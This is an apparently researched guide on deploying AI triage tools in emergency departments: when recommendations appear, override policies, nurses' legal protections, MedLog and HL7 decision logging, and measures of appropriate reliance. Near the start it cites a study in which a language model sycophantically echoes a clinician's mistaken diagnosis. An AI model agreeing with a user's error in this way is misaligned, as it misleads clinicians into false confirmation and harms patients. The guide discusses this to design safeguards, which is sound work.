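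If the tool is a language model, the hospital should hide the nurse's triage level from the model too. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes how a clinician's mistaken preliminary diagnosis can lead a model to make the same mistake, and the clinician then takes the model's agreement as confirmation. It proposes recording both judgements independently before either sees the other's, but the study did not test this safeguard.

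### Always, or only when the two disagree

Once the nurse has entered a level, the software can show its recommendation every time or only when it differs from the nurse's. Showing only disagreements saves reading time and makes each message more noticeable. But nurses may take the absence of a message as approval, even when none appears because the software has stopped receiving vital signs.

*The EM Physician's AI Stack* (He, 2026), an article for emergency physicians, warns that a statistically impressive model can do harm if it sends alerts too often or interrupts at the wrong time. If the nurse and the tool differ on 20% of 250 daily arrivals, the tool would send 50 messages a day, many of them about whether a sprained wrist is level 4 or 5. A department could show only the disagreements where the two ratings fall on either side of the line between levels 2 and 3, or are at least two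 levels apart.

A reasonable compromise is to show a small status line for every patient, such as "same level, all vital signs received", and interrupt the nurse only for an important disagreement. No trial appears to have compared these displays in triage.

### Warning the nurse when advice is doubtful

The software could also show how far to trust each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach in Lahore (NCT07328815). Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

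Physicians in the trial's treatment group saw a general reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard tests. For each case, they also saw an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green light, based on the average rating from three other language models. The control group saw only the recommendations.

The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the whole benefit came from the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. That is a useful effect from a simple measure, but the trial cannot separate the effect of the reminder from that of the lights. The abstract also does not report the share of wrong recommendations that physicians accepted.

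The study may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in practice. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When a real model misses an unusual illness, similar models may miss it too, and the light will be green. A triage tool could use a simpler signal that the nurse can check, such as "close to the threshold for level 2" or "blood pressure missing". The hospital would still have to test whether nurses start ignoring everything without a warning.

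Training alone is a weaker safeguard. In the earlier trial of physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course, wrong advice lowered scores even though only about 70% consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Hospitals still need to teach nurses what information the tool lacks and how to override it. Practice cases with wrong recommendations would probably be more useful than another lecture on automation bias, although they are also untested in triage.

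### Letting the tool raise urgency but not lower it

Undertriage is usually more dangerous for the patient than overtriage, so a hospital might let the tool's recommendation raise a patient's priority but never lower it. Under this rule, if a nurse puts a patient with sepsis at level 2, a faulty tool can't move that patient to a less urgent level.

Letting either the nurse or the tool move a patient up makes the urgent group larger. Suppose the nurse would put 250 of 1,000 patients at level 1 or 2, the tool would also choose 250, and they agree on 180 of them. The urgent group would then have 320 patients, 28% more than if the nurse had decided alone. The hospital also loses much of the benefit of moving patients to the fast track, which was the largest change after TriageGO was introduced.

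In a milder version, the tool can suggest a more urgent level, but the nurse decides. She can always choose a more urgent level than the tool suggests without giving a reason, but must give one to choose a less urgent level. This puts the extra effort on the riskier decision. Most TriageGO hospitals limit changes to one level. A hospital using this version should remove that limit for upward changes, because it restricts how far the nurse can raise the level.

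### Reasons and second opinions

Under most override policies, nurses must give a reason only when they disagree with the AI. That makes agreeing the quickest option, and the hospital gets no explanation when a nurse follows a wrong recommendation. These commission errors are the ones it most needs to understand. Requiring a reason every time would be worse, because nurses who had to give one 200 times a day would soon just type "agree."

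A nurse's agreement with the AI is most informative when she changed her mind to reach it. In *The Impact of AI on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then saw the AI's output and gave a reason for any change. When they changed the category, their reasons were split fairly evenly between a finding they had overlooked, greater trust in the AI than in themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, greater trust in the AI was the main reason.

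A triage nurse may change level 2 to level 3 because she has retaken an abnormal heart rate and learned something about the patient, or only because the screen shows 3. The hospital should therefore ask for a short reason whenever she lowers her first urgency rating to match the tool's, or chooses a less urgent level than the tool recommends.

Some disagreements justify a second opinion, particularly when one level is 1 or 2 and the other is 3 or less urgent. The second clinician should hear about the patient, or preferably see her, before hearing either level. Otherwise the recommendation may sway both clinicians. The patient should keep the more urgent level until they decide, and a nurse should never need permission to move a patient to a more urgent level.

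### What the extra steps cost

Each safeguard takes time from a job that may last only two or three minutes. Ten more seconds for each of 250 daily arrivals adds up to about 42 minutes of nursing time a day. The table also gives assumed figures for written reasons and second opinions.

| Extra step | Patients a day | Time for each | Staff time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter a first level, then read the recommendation | 250 | 10 seconds | 42 minutes |
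| Write a reason | 50 | 15 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Get a second opinion | 10 | 2 minutes for each of two people | 40 minutes |

The total is about an hour and a half, spread over every shift, and it matters most when the department is busy. A nurse who takes three minutes per patient can triage 20 people an hour, and ten extra seconds per patient reduces that to about 19. The title of *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), a study of eye doctors' views on such safeguards, suggests that time is an obstacle in other specialties too. A department should time the steps during the silent test and drop optional ones before nurses start skipping the important ones.

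### Whether nurses can really say no

All of this depends on nurses being free to disagree. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, and the charge nurse, following protocol, told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

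Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes, the expertise and judgment of our care teams".

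The account comes mainly from Hart, and nobody can know what the fluid would have done, but it shows two weaknesses in the safeguards above. Raising a patient's urgency level may not be safe if the higher level also triggers treatment, so the software's output should affect only how soon someone sees the patient. Also, a second person is little help if their role is to enforce the protocol. Hart's patient got an independent opinion because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

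Formal authority to override the AI may not be enough either. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* surveyed 162 triage nurses at nine Shanghai pilot sites who already had the final say over the triage level. It examined psychological safety, defined as feeling able to use, question or override the AI, or report concerns about it, without fear of blame.

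Nurses who felt more psychologically safe had more favourable attitudes to the system. Attitudes were about 0.4 standard deviations more favourable for each standard deviation increase in psychological safety, after allowing for how well the system fitted the nurses' work and how explainable they found it. Nurses with more favourable attitudes also had a stronger intention to use the system. All the answers came from one questionnaire at one time, so the survey cannot show that making nurses feel safer would change their attitudes. It also did not count overrides, and a stronger intention to use the system does not mean that nurses would use it well.

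Nurses' unions want legal protection for health workers who override AI. National Nurses United backed California's Assembly Bill 2575, which would have affirmed workers' right to override unsafe AI outputs without retaliation. In *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025), published by the senator's office, the union's president also accused health care corporations of using AI to cut nursing staff and replace nurses' judgement.

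Hospitals object that such a right could protect bad decisions. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill would have barred a hospital from taking adverse action against a worker over an override even when a patient was harmed. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied in Capitol Weekly that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 30, 2026, so its specific ban on punishing overrides did not become law. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that he objected because the bill would have made the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards. He did sign Assembly Bill 1979, which requires California health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement when decision support informs care.

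A federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025), would go further by requiring training, a policy allowing timely overrides, and a committee with at least as many non-managers as managers. It would also ban retaliation, including poor performance reviews and worse schedules. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Some nurses have turned to bargaining instead. Those at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in their new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

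Overrides can be careless, as the hospitals say, and the nurses who agreed least with TriageGO did worse than the software alone. But if managers investigate only the overrides that end badly, a nurse's safest choice is to accept every recommendation. A fairer policy judges both overrides and acceptances by whether the decision was reasonable given what the nurse could see and know at the time. The hospital should put that policy in writing before launch.

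### A workflow for one triage nurse at night

This version assumes a charge nurse and a doctor are elsewhere in the department. The time limits are suggestions to adjust after local testing.

1. **Look at the patient first.** If she needs lifesaving treatment, assign level 1, call for help and ignore the software.
2. **Triage as usual.** Take the history and vital signs, then enter a level. The recommendation stays hidden until then.
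3. **Check the inputs.** If a vital sign is missing or wrong, correct it or disregard the recommendation.
4. **If the levels match,** confirm and move on.
5. **If the tool's level is more urgent,** use it for now and recheck the factors it lists. To return to a less urgent level, write a short reason. If that would move the patient from level 1 or 2 to level 3, 4 or 5, call the charge nurse or doctor first.
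6. **If the tool's level is less urgent,** keep your own. No reason is necessary. To move down to the tool's level, write what changed your mind, and make the same call if the patient would leave level 1 or 2.
7. **When you call,** describe the patient before mentioning either level. If nobody answers within five minutes, the more urgent level stands.
8. **Treat the level as a place in the queue.** It does not authorise fluids, drugs or tests. If you think an order is unsafe, stop and call the doctor directly.
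9. **If more than five people are waiting for triage,** skip written reasons for disagreements between levels 4 and 5, and ask the charge nurse for help. Keep entering your own level first.
10. **If the software fails,** continue without it, note the time and tell the charge nurse, who can switch it off for the rest of the shift.

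## Recording each recommendation and what was done with it

A nurse following this workflow makes several decisions within a few minutes, but many record systems will store only her final triage level. A hospital that wants to know how the recommendation affected her decisions therefore has to plan what to record before launch.

### Why the chart and the logs are not enough

Hospitals already have partial records of triage decisions in three places. The first is the patient's chart, which contains the acuity level, vital signs and triage note. The chart rarely shows whether the level came from the nurse or the software. If someone changes the level later, the triage screen may show only the newest one.

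The second is the record system's audit log. Researchers have used these logs to study how clinicians work, but Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) point out in *A global log for medical AI* that the logs do not capture the use of AI models.

The third is the vendor's log, which contains the data the model received and the recommendation it produced. But the vendor may never learn whether the recommendation reached the nurse's screen, what she decided, or whether she had already chosen the same level.

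The three records are hard to combine afterwards because the systems may use different patient numbers and their clocks may not match. If the vendor's clock runs two minutes fast, a recommendation that the nurse saw before deciding can appear to have arrived after her decision. None of the three records includes the triage level she had in mind before she saw the recommendation.

### MedLog's nine fields

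Noori and colleagues propose MedLog, a standard for what to store each time a medical AI model runs. Each record covers one run and has nine fields. They modelled the standard on syslog, a format computer systems have long used to log events. They tested it on four tools in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States, but none of the tools did emergency department triage.

| Field | What it contains | Example from triage |
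|---|---|---|
| Header | Record number, times, computer system, MedLog version | Run started at 21:58:11 |
| Model | Name and version, with links to its documentation | Site model 4.2 |
| User | The program that called the model and, where possible, the person using it | Triage screen, nurse 117 |
| Target | The patient or other subject of the output | Visit 48213 |
| Inputs | The data given to the model, or a pointer to them | Age, complaint, vital signs |
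| Internal artifacts | By-products of the calculation | Probabilities and Shapley values |
| Outputs | What the software produced for people to read | "Level 2" and the sentence explaining it |
| Outcomes | What clinicians did and what happened to the patient, where known | Admission to intensive care |
| Feedback | The user's ratings or comments | "Tool had no medical history" |

Several of these fields need care in an emergency department. MedLog requires only the name of the program that called the model, and Noori and colleagues acknowledge that individual clinicians are harder to identify in a hospital team than in an outpatient clinic. If two triage nurses share a login, the record may name the wrong one. Each nurse should therefore sign in separately, such as by tapping a badge.

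The record should contain the input values the model received, even if they were wrong. If a nurse corrects a heart rate from 140 to 104 after the software has recommended level 2, the chart will show 104, and a reviewer will not be able to tell why the software recommended that level. The Swiss pilot saved space by storing pointers to the hospital's database instead of the data. A hospital that does this has to make sure that later corrections do not overwrite the original values.

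Artifacts and outputs are easy to confuse, but the nurse saw only the outputs, so only they could have influenced her. If a language model writes a page of reasoning and the screen shows one sentence of it, the page is an artifact and the sentence is an output.

Outcomes are the hardest field to fill in. A patient may go to intensive care hours later, after many other decisions, so Noori and colleagues recommend recording how strongly each outcome is linked to the AI's recommendation. The link is strong for a triage level that the nurse enters on the same screen 20 seconds later, and weak for a death in another hospital three days later.

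### Building a record from messages

No system can fill all nine fields at once, since the outcome comes long after the recommendation. MedLog therefore builds each record from a series of messages. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification*, from the Harvard laboratory of one of the researchers, defines five kinds:

1. the start of a run, with the model, user, patient and inputs
2. an internal artifact
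3. content shown to a person
4. an outcome
5. feedback from the user

Every message has its own number and time, and a shared run number can link related messages. Nobody can edit a message once it has been sent. If a nurse corrects her reason, the system sends a new message and the old one remains.

The first message is sent before the model has finished, so a crash still leaves a record, but with no output. This is useful for a second check, which normally stays silent when it agrees with the nurse. Without the first message, a reviewer could not tell a check that found nothing wrong from one that never ran. Noori and colleagues also advise writing the log in the background so that logging doesn't delay recommendations.

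Logging every use of AI in a hospital could produce gigabytes to terabytes of data a day. In the Swiss pilot, the software recalculated each intensive care patient's risk every five minutes, producing 223,840 records for 212 patients. To limit the volume, MedLog allows a hospital to keep a compact record of every run and add artifacts only during a pilot, after an update, for a random sample, or when something suggests a high risk. The hospital can also delete the bulky parts sooner than the rest.

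If a triage tool ran once per patient, a department with 250 arrivals a day would create about 91,000 records a year. At an assumed 10 kilobytes each, these would take up less than one gigabyte, so there is little reason to keep only a sample. Keeping one record in ten would also leave the hospital with no record for about nine out of ten patients who came to harm.

Recording only the tool's warnings would be worse, because the tool would keep no record of a patient with sepsis whom it wrongly put at level 3. The Vietnamese pilot created a record only when the estimated probability of severe tetanus passed 50%, which was enough to study the alerts. Noori and colleagues warn that selective logging can miss slow failures and long-term automation bias, which develop in cases that look routine. A hospital should keep the compact record for every patient and sample only the artifacts.

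### What triage needs besides

MedLog describes what the model did, and has no field for what a person thought before the model ran. A triage record also needs that first judgement, the time the recommendation appeared, the final triage level and the reason for it. The final level and the reason could go under outcomes and feedback, but MedLog includes both only when they are available.

The table shows why the hospital needs the first judgement.

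| First judgement | Recommendation | Final level | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | No change to the level |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | The nurse lowered the patient's urgency |
| Not recorded | 3 | 3 | Unknown |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | The nurse moved part of the way |

The first three rows all count as agreement, although in the second the nurse gave up her own, more urgent level. The last row counts as an override, but the recommendation probably changed her mind.

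The time of display matters because the recommendation may appear well after the model has finished, especially if the screen hides it until the nurse has entered her own level. A nurse who confirms a recommended level 3 half a second after it appears cannot have read the explanation. A two-minute gap is much weaker evidence that she did, since someone may have interrupted her.

### What existing standards can carry

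HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes formats that cover much of this record-keeping. One of them, *CDS Hooks*, connects a record system to outside decision support software. At a chosen point in the clinician's work, the record system sends data to the software, which returns a "card" containing its advice. The record system can then send feedback giving the card's number, the time of the clinician's action and whether the outcome was "accepted" or "overridden".

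The record system can include a reason with an override, but it doesn't have to. If it does, HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback*, the technical definition of the message, requires the reason to contain a code, a comment or both. HL7 sets no standard list of codes, so vendors and hospitals write their own.

The feedback message has several gaps for triage. It has no field for why a clinician accepted a recommendation, and it omits her first judgement, the time the card was displayed and, after an override, the triage level she chose. It also doesn't name her, although the original request normally does. If she ignores the card, the record system sends nothing, so a card she read and silently dismissed looks the same as one she never noticed.

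Vendors don't have to support feedback, and the record system sends none for a card without a number. The hospital should therefore ask to see a real feedback message from its own system before relying on this route. It should also store all times in one form, because CDS Hooks uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), while charts usually use local time, which changes by an hour twice a year in many countries.

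Two other formats belong to FHIR, HL7's general standard for health data. *Resource AuditEvent* describes an audit log entry, which records who did what, where, when and why. HL7 intends these entries for security, privacy and records staff, and servers should not generally let anyone change or delete them. Several systems may log the same event, and HL7 welcomes the duplicates because a mismatch can reveal a fault. AuditEvent is well suited to showing who opened a decision record, but not to recording a nurse's reason for a decision, because the doctor who takes over the patient would never see it.

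The other format, Provenance, describes how a piece of information came to exist. For an acuity level, it could list the nurse, the AI system and version, and the data the system used. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still under development, uses Provenance this way, and the record can also name a person who verified the result. Provenance is optional in the guide, which requires only a label on any data that AI has influenced. The label does not show whether a clinician reviewed the output.

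It is unclear whether a triage level counts as influenced by AI if the nurse chose it before seeing the recommendation and then kept it. A hospital could label every level that a nurse confirms after a recommendation has appeared, and use the decision record to find out what influence the recommendation had.

In an earlier draft, HL7 suggested that readers might need to scrutinise an AI result less if a person had verified it. Less scrutiny is risky in triage, where "verified" may mean only that someone clicked once. HL7 also warned in that draft that recording the whole process takes a lot of space and might not be justified after a system's early use. This is a reasonable concern for a chain of AI agents, but a compact triage record is small enough to keep for every patient.

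### One decision recorded well

In this invented example, a 71-year-old man arrives on foot, coughing and short of breath, with a blood oxygen of 90%. The nurse chooses level 3, but the tool recommends level 2. Under the workflow above, he stays at level 2 while she checks, and she has to call a colleague before moving him back to level 3.

| Item | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
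| Patient | Visit 48213 | Automatic |
| Nurse | 117 | Automatic, from her sign-in |
| First judgement | Level 3 at 21:58:10 | Nurse |
| Model | Site model 4.2, threshold set 7 | Automatic |
| Inputs | Male, 71, short of breath; heart rate 98, breathing rate 20, blood pressure 128/74, oxygen 90%; no history on file | Automatic |
| Calculation | Risk of critical care 9%; level 2 starts at 6% | Automatic |
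| Text shown | "Level 2: raised risk of critical care because of low blood oxygen (90%), age and breathlessness. No medical history on file." | Automatic |
| Time shown | 21:58:13 | Automatic |
| Level during the check | Level 2 from 21:58:13 | Automatic |
| Second opinion | Charge nurse 042 saw the patient before hearing either level and chose level 3 at 22:01:30 | Charge nurse |
| Final level | Level 3 at 22:02:05 | Nurse |
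| Reason | Code: knew something the tool did not have. Comment: "Has COPD. Clinic card gives usual oxygen as 88–91%. Full sentences, no more breathless than usual. Recheck 22:30." | Nurse |
| Repeat vital signs | Oxygen 85%, breathing rate 30 at 22:31 | Automatic, from the chart |
| Revised level | Level 2 at 22:32. "Short phrases only, oxygen below his usual. Moved to room 4, doctor told." | Nurse |
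| Outcome | Intensive care at 01:15 | Automatic, from the bed system |

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) is a long-term lung condition in which low blood oxygen can be normal for the patient. The nurse's reason is useful because a reviewer can check whether the clinic card gives that range and whether the chart shows she repeated the vital signs when she planned to. The later entry also covers what the Emergency Nurses Association expects when a triage level changes.

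A CDS Hooks feedback message would include the override, the code, the comment and the time, 22:02:05, but not the first judgement, the charge nurse's opinion or anything that happened afterwards.

### The same decision recorded badly

The chart of a department with no decision record might contain only this:

> Acuity level: 2. AI recommendation reviewed. Clinical judgement used.

Each statement in the entry is true, but the entry is seriously misleading. The system replaced level 3 with level 2 when the man got worse, so the entry no longer shows the half hour he spent at level 3. Because the vendor's log also shows level 2, anyone who compares the two records will count this case as agreement, even though the nurse overrode the recommendation and the patient deteriorated.

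The entry "Clinical judgement used" could apply to any patient. It does not mention the lung disease or the clinic card, so it cannot be used to show whether the nurse had a reason or how strong that reason was. If she writes a fuller account at the end of her shift, it may well be accurate, but by then she knows how the case turned out. The system should accept the late entry, record when it was written, and leave the original unchanged.

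### What clinicians enter when software asks why

The best evidence on recorded reasons comes from prescribing, where hospitals have for many years asked clinicians to explain overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) examined drug interaction warnings at 36 American primary care practices, where clinicians had to choose a reason from a list to override a warning. It reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode warnings most often, so the results may be worse than average.

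Clinicians chose "other" for 98 of these overrides. The system asked them to explain, but they left the box empty for 80 of the 98. The researchers found a possible reason in the patients' notes for 70 of those 80. An empty box therefore doesn't mean the clinician had no reason, and some may have felt they had already written it down.

The reasons were also unreliable when they described what clinicians planned to do. Among the overrides that the researchers judged appropriate, clinicians had marked 121 "will monitor as recommended", but according to the charts they did the monitoring in only 43. In the worked example, "Recheck 22:30" would not show that the recheck happened without the vital signs recorded at 22:31.

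Larger datasets contain even less information about why users overrode alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers about 4.2 million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7% of them and "physician approved override" for another 43.3%, which identifies who made the decision but not why they made it. Users typed a comment in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and 68% of the comments were meaningless, such as "CCCC". *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* covers 6,551 overrides at one hospital, of which 13% had no reason and 0.6% had a comment.

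Requiring doctors to respond to an alert also creates problems. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a blood pressure alert for patients with kidney disease. Doctors could close it only by accepting it, postponing it or giving a reason for overriding it. They overrode 59.6% of the 1,243 alerts and postponed 14.6%. Postponing required no explanation, and Samal and colleagues suspect that some doctors did it to avoid answering. In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake. One comment read, "PLEASE ELIMINATE A BPA THAT STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT" (a BPA is an alert in that system).

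The buttons were also a poor record of what doctors did. Some "overrides" had comments such as "done", which suggests that the doctor agreed. Doctors who placed a recommended drug or blood test order through the alert usually did not sign it. But many placed the order elsewhere in the system, so doctors who saw the alert still ordered the recommended care in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for those who did not see it. A triage system should therefore determine agreement by comparing the recommended and final levels, and never from which button the nurse pressed.

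### Choosing the reasons

Codes are quick to enter and easy to count, but only a comment can mention a clinic card. A hospital probably needs both, with a short list of codes that apply to accepting a recommendation as well as overriding it. For example:

- I retook or corrected a measurement.
- I knew something the tool did not have.
- The patient looked better or worse than the numbers.
- The tool listed something I had overlooked.
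- I trusted the tool more than my own judgement.
- Something else (please write it).

Trainee radiologists often gave the fifth reason when researchers asked why they had changed a reading, though it may look embarrassing on the list. A hospital that leaves it out will get less honest answers and find it harder to spot automation bias. "Clinical judgement" should not be on the list, because it applies to every decision.

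The nurse should have to add a comment only when the choice affects whether the patient is at level 2 or level 3, or when she selects "something else". Comments used to take a long time to analyse because someone had to read them all. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) used a language model to summarise them. This could save a lot of work, but a summary of incident reports can hide rare, serious events (He), and the same could happen with override comments. A person should still read every comment about a patient who later needed critical care.

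### What to put in the chart

The chart should include the triage levels and their times, the tool's recommendation, and the nurse's reason for the decision, because the next clinician needs to know them. The probabilities, Shapley values and model settings can stay in a separate decision record linked to the chart.

Noori and colleagues suggest a similar split, in which outputs that inform care stay in the chart and MedLog stores pointers to them. They note that this keeps MedLog separate from the legal medical record. A hospital should not use this separation to withhold the decision record from patients or courts, who may still be entitled to request it.

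One argument against showing the recommendation in the chart is that a doctor who reads "level 2" may give it too much weight, just as the nurse might. But the doctor also needs to know when the nurse has overridden a warning. The hospital can reduce the risk by placing the nurse's reason before the recommendation. It should also find out whether an AI result arrives as a separate chart entry, part of a note or a figure on a dashboard, because a result that exists only on a dashboard may be gone by morning.

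### Versions and retention

The recorded version covers more than the model. The same model can recommend level 2 one week and level 3 the next for the same case if someone changes a threshold or the way the record system supplies vital signs. A language model's output also depends on the vendor's instructions, and the company that runs the model may update it without changing its name. The simplest solution is to keep a numbered register of complete set-ups, including the wording on the screen and the list of reason codes. Each decision record can then identify the set-up by its number alone.

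The hospital should keep the compact record for as long as the chart, for the reasons given in the discussion of European law. It can delete artifacts sooner, perhaps after a year, unless a complaint or an incident involves the patient. It also has to keep the register for as long as the records, or someone reading them ten years later won't know what "reason 4" or "threshold set 7" means.

### Who may read what

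A decision record contains a patient's health data and evidence about a nurse's performance. Noori and colleagues recommend protecting it as strictly as the rest of the health record, with encryption, access according to each person's role, and a log of who looked. They also want clinicians to have a strong voice in the body that governs the data. One way to divide access is as follows:

| Reader | What they can see | Nurse's name |
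|---|---|---|
| Clinicians treating the patient | Levels, recommendation and reason | Shown |
| The nurse | Her own records and what happened to her patients | Shown |
| Audit team | All records | Replaced by a code |
| Reviewer of a particular incident | The full record for that patient | Shown, after a logged request |
| Line manager | Totals for the department | Hidden |
| Vendor | Inputs, outputs and final levels, without patients' names | Hidden |

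With access to her own results, the nurse could see which of her level 3 patients later went to intensive care, feedback that triage nurses rarely get.

Replacing names with codes gives staff limited protection. If only one triage nurse works at night, anyone with the rota can identify her from the time of the record. The audit team therefore needs a written rule against identifying staff. The rule should allow exceptions, because a hospital has to be able to find and help a nurse who repeatedly accepts dangerous recommendations. One named person, such as the patient safety lead, could hold the key to the codes and use it only under conditions that staff have seen in advance.

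Noori and colleagues note that someone with enough inputs and outputs could imitate a vendor's model or work out what data trained it. Vendors therefore have a fair reason to restrict what the hospital passes to other companies, but not to deny the hospital its own records.

### Whether recording becomes box-ticking

Nurses can reasonably object that every new field takes time away from patients and that people soon fill in forms without thinking. The prescribing studies support this objection, since clinicians spent time typing thousands of entries like "CCCC" that contained no useful information.

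However, the nurse does not have to enter most of a decision record. In the worked example, software supplies ten of the 15 items, the charge nurse supplies one, and the nurse enters four. She would have entered the final and revised levels even without the tool. When her level and the tool's match, she enters her level and confirms it. The main extra work is writing reasons, which takes about 13 minutes a day on the earlier estimate.

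The hospital can reduce this work further by letting the nurse link to a sentence in her triage note instead of retyping it. It should also let her leave the reason blank when the department is overwhelmed, and record it as "not given". This is more accurate than a random letter entered to fill the field, and a cluster of blanks on Friday nights may show that the department needs another nurse.

Managers should not set a target for completed reasons. Noori and colleagues warn that once a measure is derived from a log, people may improve the measure without improving care. A better test is to read 50 reasons after the first month and count how many contain a fact that someone could check. If few do, the hospital should ask for reasons less often or change the list.

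## Auditing the records

A department that keeps decision records will have thousands of them after a few months, and someone has to use them to work out whether nurses follow the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong. The agreement rate is the most misleading figure for this, although it is the easiest to calculate because it needs only the recommended and final levels.

### Two nurses who both agree 90% of the time

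Suppose two nurses each see 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. For simplicity, the only choice that counts is whether a patient belongs in levels 1–2 or in a less urgent level. With only two options, a nurse who overrides a wrong recommendation must be right.

| | Nurse A | Nurse B |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right recommendation | 850 | 810 |
| Follows a wrong recommendation | 50 | 90 |
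| Overrides a right recommendation | 50 | 90 |
| Overrides a wrong recommendation | 50 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 820 |

Nurses A and B each agree with the tool in 900 of 1,000 cases, so both have an agreement rate of 90%. But nurse B makes 80 more mistakes than nurse A, and a manager who saw only the agreement rates would think the nurses were equally good.

### Measures that tell the nurses apart

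Better measures require the correct triage level for each patient, the nurse's first judgement, or both. Suppose that before seeing the tool's recommendations, each nurse was right about 830 patients, of whom the tool was right about 760 and wrong about 70. Suppose too that both nurses kept every first judgement that matched the tool's recommendation.

| Measure | Formula | Fields needed | Nurse A | Nurse B |
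|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Recommendations followed ÷ all recommendations | Recommended and final levels | 90% | 90% |
| Switch rate | Changes to the tool's level ÷ cases where the first judgement differed from it | First, recommended and final levels | 52% | 52% |
| Acceptance of wrong recommendations | Wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations | Recommended, final and right levels | 50% | 90% |
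| Rejection of right recommendations | Right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations | Recommended, final and right levels | 6% | 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | Mistakes corrected ÷ cases where the nurse was first wrong and the tool right | All four levels | 64% | 36% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first judgements kept ÷ cases where the nurse was first right and the tool wrong | All four levels | 71% | 14% |

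Schemmer and colleagues defined the last two measures in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas.

The switch rate doesn't distinguish the two nurses because each changed 110 decisions. Nurse A's changes corrected 90 mistakes and introduced 20. Nurse B's corrected 50 and introduced 60, so he would have made 10 fewer mistakes without the software. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares the performance of people using AI with that of the AI alone and the people alone. By that test, even nurse A could improve, because she made 900 correct decisions, the same number as the tool alone.

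The first judgement also shows how many errors the software caused. Nurse A accepted 50 wrong recommendations, but she had already chosen the same wrong level in 30 of those cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the first decision and the advice match, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) limits its measures of appropriate reliance to cases of initial disagreement for the same reason. A hospital should still count those 30 errors, whoever was to blame, because the patients waited too long or took someone else's place in the queue.

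If the tool shows its recommendation before the nurse has chosen a level, the hospital can't calculate the switch rate or either relative measure, but it can still calculate the other three measures.

The audit team should report how often staff accept wrong AI advice separately from how often they reject correct advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). A hospital that tracked only the overall score would have recorded an improvement even though people still accepted most of the wrong advice.

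Real triage has five levels, which complicates the formulas. If the nurse first chooses level 4, the tool recommends level 3 and the patient belongs at level 2, the nurse and the tool have made different errors, and neither relative measure counts the case. The simplest solution is to use the boundary between levels 2 and 3 as the cutoff for the main safety figures, and to count undertriage and overtriage separately.

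None of these measures has an accepted target value. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers had not settled on a common set of metrics. Twenty of the experiments used novices as participants, so their results are a poor guide to what an experienced triage nurse should achieve.

### Deciding afterwards what the right level was

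All but two of the measures depend on knowing the correct triage level, which nobody can look up. In *A decade of triage with the Manchester Triage System*, Gräff, Berger and colleagues (2026) studied 355,135 patients at a German hospital and note that triage has no gold standard. Like most researchers, they used later events instead: admission, intensive care, and death within 12 hours or 30 days.

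Outcomes are easy to collect for every patient, but triage itself changes them. As in testing before launch, a level 2 patient who recovers because of early treatment can look overtriaged. Conversely, a patient who could safely have waited 30 minutes at level 3 may wait four hours, deteriorate and need intensive care, which makes a reasonable level look like undertriage. A high recommended level may also make a doctor more inclined to admit the patient, and the admission then seems to confirm the recommendation.

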